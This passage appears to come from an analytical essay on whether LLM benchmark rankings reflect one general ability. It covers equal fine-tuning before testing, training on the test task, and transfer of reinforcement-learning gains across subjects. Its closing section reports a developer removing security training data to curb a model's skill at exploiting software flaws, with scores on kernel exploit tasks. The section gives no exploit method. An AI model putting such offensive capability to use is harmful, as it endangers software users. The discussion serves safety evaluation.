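| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First-component share | 70% | 86% |
| Second-component share | 13% | 7% |
| Participation ratio, calculated from the shares | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The first component leaves 14% of the variance in the fine-tuned score matrix unexplained. Zhang and colleagues call the matrix "essentially rank one", although a matrix has rank one only if a single component reproduces it exactly.

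The biggest change was on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that require a short written answer. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th out of 61 on NQ-Open before fine-tuning, below a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters, and 14th afterwards. The much larger Qwen model surely knew at least as many facts as GPT-2, so before fine-tuning it was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring rule didn't accept.

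#### Predicting ordinary text

The same study compared benchmark rankings with rankings by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It used 2025 text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and research abstracts so that none of the models could have seen it in training. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.48 for the models as released and 0.74 after fine-tuning.

For base models, the agreement between perplexity before fine-tuning and benchmark results afterward was 0.78. This is evidence that the ranking after fine-tuning partly reflects differences the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the figure was only 0.51. Instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their benchmark scores, which supports Kaplan's objection that loss does not capture what a model learns in later training.

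#### Checks

Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61. This would be expected if preparation matters and examples provide a weaker form of it. Noise in the test scores does not explain the increase after fine-tuning. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.51 to 0.80. When Zhang and colleagues treated statistically insignificant differences between models as ties, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

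Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with fine-tuning. Equal preparation is most likely to fail on these, so dropping them may have helped the result a little. The researchers also dropped one benchmark whose original ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others. Keeping it would have lowered the starting figure, so dropping it probably made the improvement look smaller.

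### Training on the test task

The idea behind the experiment comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). In the paper, "training on the test task" means using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, for example by including multiple-choice questions in the training text. This differs from cheating, which means training on the actual test questions.

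"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, both gaps shrank to about half a point and were no longer statistically significant.

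In a further experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap using only the older models, by fine-tuning a copy of each on the relevant kind of task. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals again removed the difference. Task preparation can therefore produce a gap of the right size, though this does not prove that it caused the original one.

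The newer models' advantage depended on the format of the questions. They had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. A large advantage appeared when the same questions listed the options and the model had to pick one, as in MMLU. The newer models were better at taking multiple-choice tests, and they can't just have memorised the answers, because that would have helped in both formats.

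Preparation like this can create a second dimension if developers do it to different degrees and for different tasks, because their models will then differ in ways that have little to do with size or general quality. Equal fine-tuning should shrink those differences, and it did. Zhang and colleagues infer that the extra components in ordinary benchmark data may reflect task-specific training. In a later piece about the study, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang is more cautious and says that what drives these components "remains an open question".

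One reason for caution is that fine-tuning could raise the correlations by spreading models out, the reverse of range restriction. Before fine-tuning, even a capable model may score close to chance. Afterward, the stronger models can pull ahead while the weakest stay near chance. If the benchmarks correlate about equally and benchmark-specific variation stays the same, widening the spread in general ability by a factor of 1.6 would raise the first-component share from 70% to 86%. Comparing the spread of scores in percentage points before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the increase came from this effect.

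Some structure also remained after fine-tuning, and in one case it became clearer. Agreement between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, was originally 0.55, about the same as their agreement with other subjects. After fine-tuning it rose to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.77 between maths and the other categories. This could reflect a maths ability that uneven preparation had hidden, but it isn't clearly separate from other abilities, because GSM8K's agreement with a set of medical exam questions was almost as high (0.82).

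Differences in preparation also matter to anyone using the models. If one developer trains heavily on coding and another doesn't, the first developer's model will write better programs. Scores after equal fine-tuning measure what Zhang and colleagues call a model's "potential", which is useful to someone planning to adapt a model, but a buyer who will use the model as released needs the original scores.

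### How far the result reaches

The models in the study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Among those with known training compute, the most heavily trained used more than 5,000 times as much as the least. The first component rises with compute, so a range this wide was likely to make it strong. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size.

| Parameters | Average τ as released | Average τ after fine-tuning |
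|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement between benchmarks in every group. But among 7-billion-parameter models, τ was still only 0.28 after fine-tuning, which means that two benchmarks ranked 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of these groups are small and contain models with similar scores, so noise affects their rankings more.

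Within model families, too, one factor seems to dominate only when the models differ widely in scale, even when they are equally prepared. After fine-tuning, the first component captured 93% of the variance among the 26 Qwen models and 89 to 92% among the Llama, Pythia and Gemma models, but only 67% among the seven Yi models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the Yi models had similar amounts of training compute.

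It is unknown whether these findings apply to the most capable models. The study includes no commercial models, no models trained to reason at length, and no tests in which a model works as an agent. Nearly all the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Extending the method would be hard because some companies don't allow outsiders to fine-tune their models and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

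The preparation was also light, with at most 50,000 examples per benchmark and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. That is enough to teach a model a test's format, but it is unlikely to match the effect of months of reinforcement learning on software projects. BenchPress's second factor, which separates coding from competition maths, could reflect such specialised training, so a few hours of fine-tuning might not remove it.

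### Does training on one subject improve others?

Developers now do much of their later training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. An older method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate worked solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used each method to train the same base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same maths problems and nothing else. A larger Qwen model generated the solutions for supervised fine-tuning.

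| Benchmark | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

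Both methods greatly improved the model's maths, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. A second version, which imitated shorter solutions without extended reasoning, did equally badly on IFEval, the instruction-following test (41.4). Reinforcement learning raised the model's scores on every benchmark in the table, though instruction following barely changed.

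Reinforcement learning raised the average score across four maths benchmarks by 26 points, programming scores by 11 points (0.42 times as much) and scores on medical questions by 2.6 points (0.1 times as much). Suppose that training on programming or medicine transferred to maths equally strongly, and that points on different tests were comparable. If developers then chose independently how much to train on each subject, the correlation would be about 0.7 between maths and programming scores but only 0.2 between maths and medicine.

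These ratios are crude, and some of the gains have little to do with reasoning. A base model has had no practice at answering questions in a set format. The planning score rose by more than 50 points with either method, which seems to have more to do with learning the answer format than learning to plan. HaluEval has yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% must mean that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. Some of the apparent damage from imitation may therefore be a loss of the ability to answer in the right format.

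Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models trained for reasoning. Most that had improved at maths did not carry the gains over to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation, possibly because reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces and so changes the model less. In Huan and colleagues' own experiment, reinforcement learning shifted the model's choice of words less than imitation did, on maths and on other subjects.

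*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast within mathematics. Reinforcement learning on producing counterexamples to mathematical statements raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83% to 88%, even though the training included no GSM8K problems. Imitation alone left accuracy at 82%.

#### Some subjects gain more than others

Models seem to get better at maths whatever they are trained on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six areas. The models improved at maths, programming and science after training in other areas, but improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables mainly after training on those same tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026)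 reports similar results for a smaller Qwen3 model, which improved at maths after training in any of four areas but needed task-specific data to improve at logic and puzzles.

If all these scores depended on one ability, training that raised it should have helped with logic too. But a test that is too hard for a model can hide an improvement, and Cheng and colleagues found the least transfer on the tests with the lowest starting scores. They suggest another explanation, that the original training text contained a lot of maths, programming and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out what the model already knows about them. They cite earlier work in which models improved at maths even when the rewards came from random or wrong answers. An improvement in maths after training on something else is therefore poor evidence that the two share an ability.

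Other results are similarly hard to interpret. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%, but the model remained poor at the games, so it had little skill at them to transfer. *Chart-RL* (2026) reports that training on charts produced a relative improvement of 55.6% on visual maths, but at most 16.7% on two tests of reading charts. When the untrained task improves more than the trained one, the cause is more likely to be a better answer format or a more careful approach than a specific new skill.

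Some experiments show more clearly what has transferred. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to use code while solving maths problems and then did better on physics, business, philosophy and biology questions. It had learned when and how to use a tool, without gaining any knowledge of biology. This fits the theory of overlapping processes, in which many tasks depend on the same few skills.

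#### When training on one subject hurts another

The studies disagree about whether maths training helps programming. Huan and colleagues found that it did, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it lowered programming scores. The same paper reports that maths training raised the average puzzle score from 9% to 21% or 24%, depending on the training data, whereas Cheng and colleagues and *When Domains Interact* found little transfer from maths to puzzles.

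The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of maths problems and another mostly on hard ones. The second model scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, which tests short programs (73.1% against 82.3%). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap is about 15 problems. On a harder programming test, the two models scored almost the same.

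Training can also give opposite strengths to models that start out the same. Cheng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on all six areas and compared the result with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same base model but concentrates on maths.

| | Trained on six areas | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.3 | 22.0 |
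| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Zebra puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 |

No single ability could rank these two models correctly on every test. They have the same size and original training, so the differences must come from the later training. But the gap on zebra puzzles (in which clues determine who lives in which house) probably reflects more than logical ability. Open-Reasoner-Zero scores 0.5% even with partial credit, so it is probably not answering in the expected form. Cheng and colleagues' model had practised on puzzles of exactly this type. Giving Open-Reasoner-Zero the same practice before the test, as in Train-before-Test, would show how much of the gap remains.

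This kind of specialisation can be avoided. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on an equal mixture of all six areas, it did about as well in each as the models trained on that area alone. Improving one of these skills therefore need not make another worse. But the mixture contained six times as many problems in total, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn all six areas with no more training data than it needs for one.

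### Removing one ability

If an ability is separable, a developer should be able to remove it without affecting the model's other abilities. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something close to this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up its later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in two stages of that training, then removed that material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

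It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
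| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the security material | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, so that material taught the model something that general coding did not. But the released model, trained without it, still made 83% of the other version's improvement over K3, or 73% on a logit scale, so most of the gain in hacking came from training that wasn't about hacking. We would expect this if finding and exploiting flaws mostly uses the same skills as other difficult programming, plus a smaller set of specialized skills.

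The 83% could overstate how much hacking depends on general skill. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security, and general coding data contains plenty of debugging that is useful to an attacker. A model trained on no security material might do far worse.

The comparison also can't show whether the removal affected only hacking. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5. Maier and Constantin give no such score for the version trained with the security material. A score of 75% for that version would mean the removal weakened coding in general, while 66% would mean its effect was selective. Moonshot has both versions and could find out by running them on the same broad set of benchmarks.
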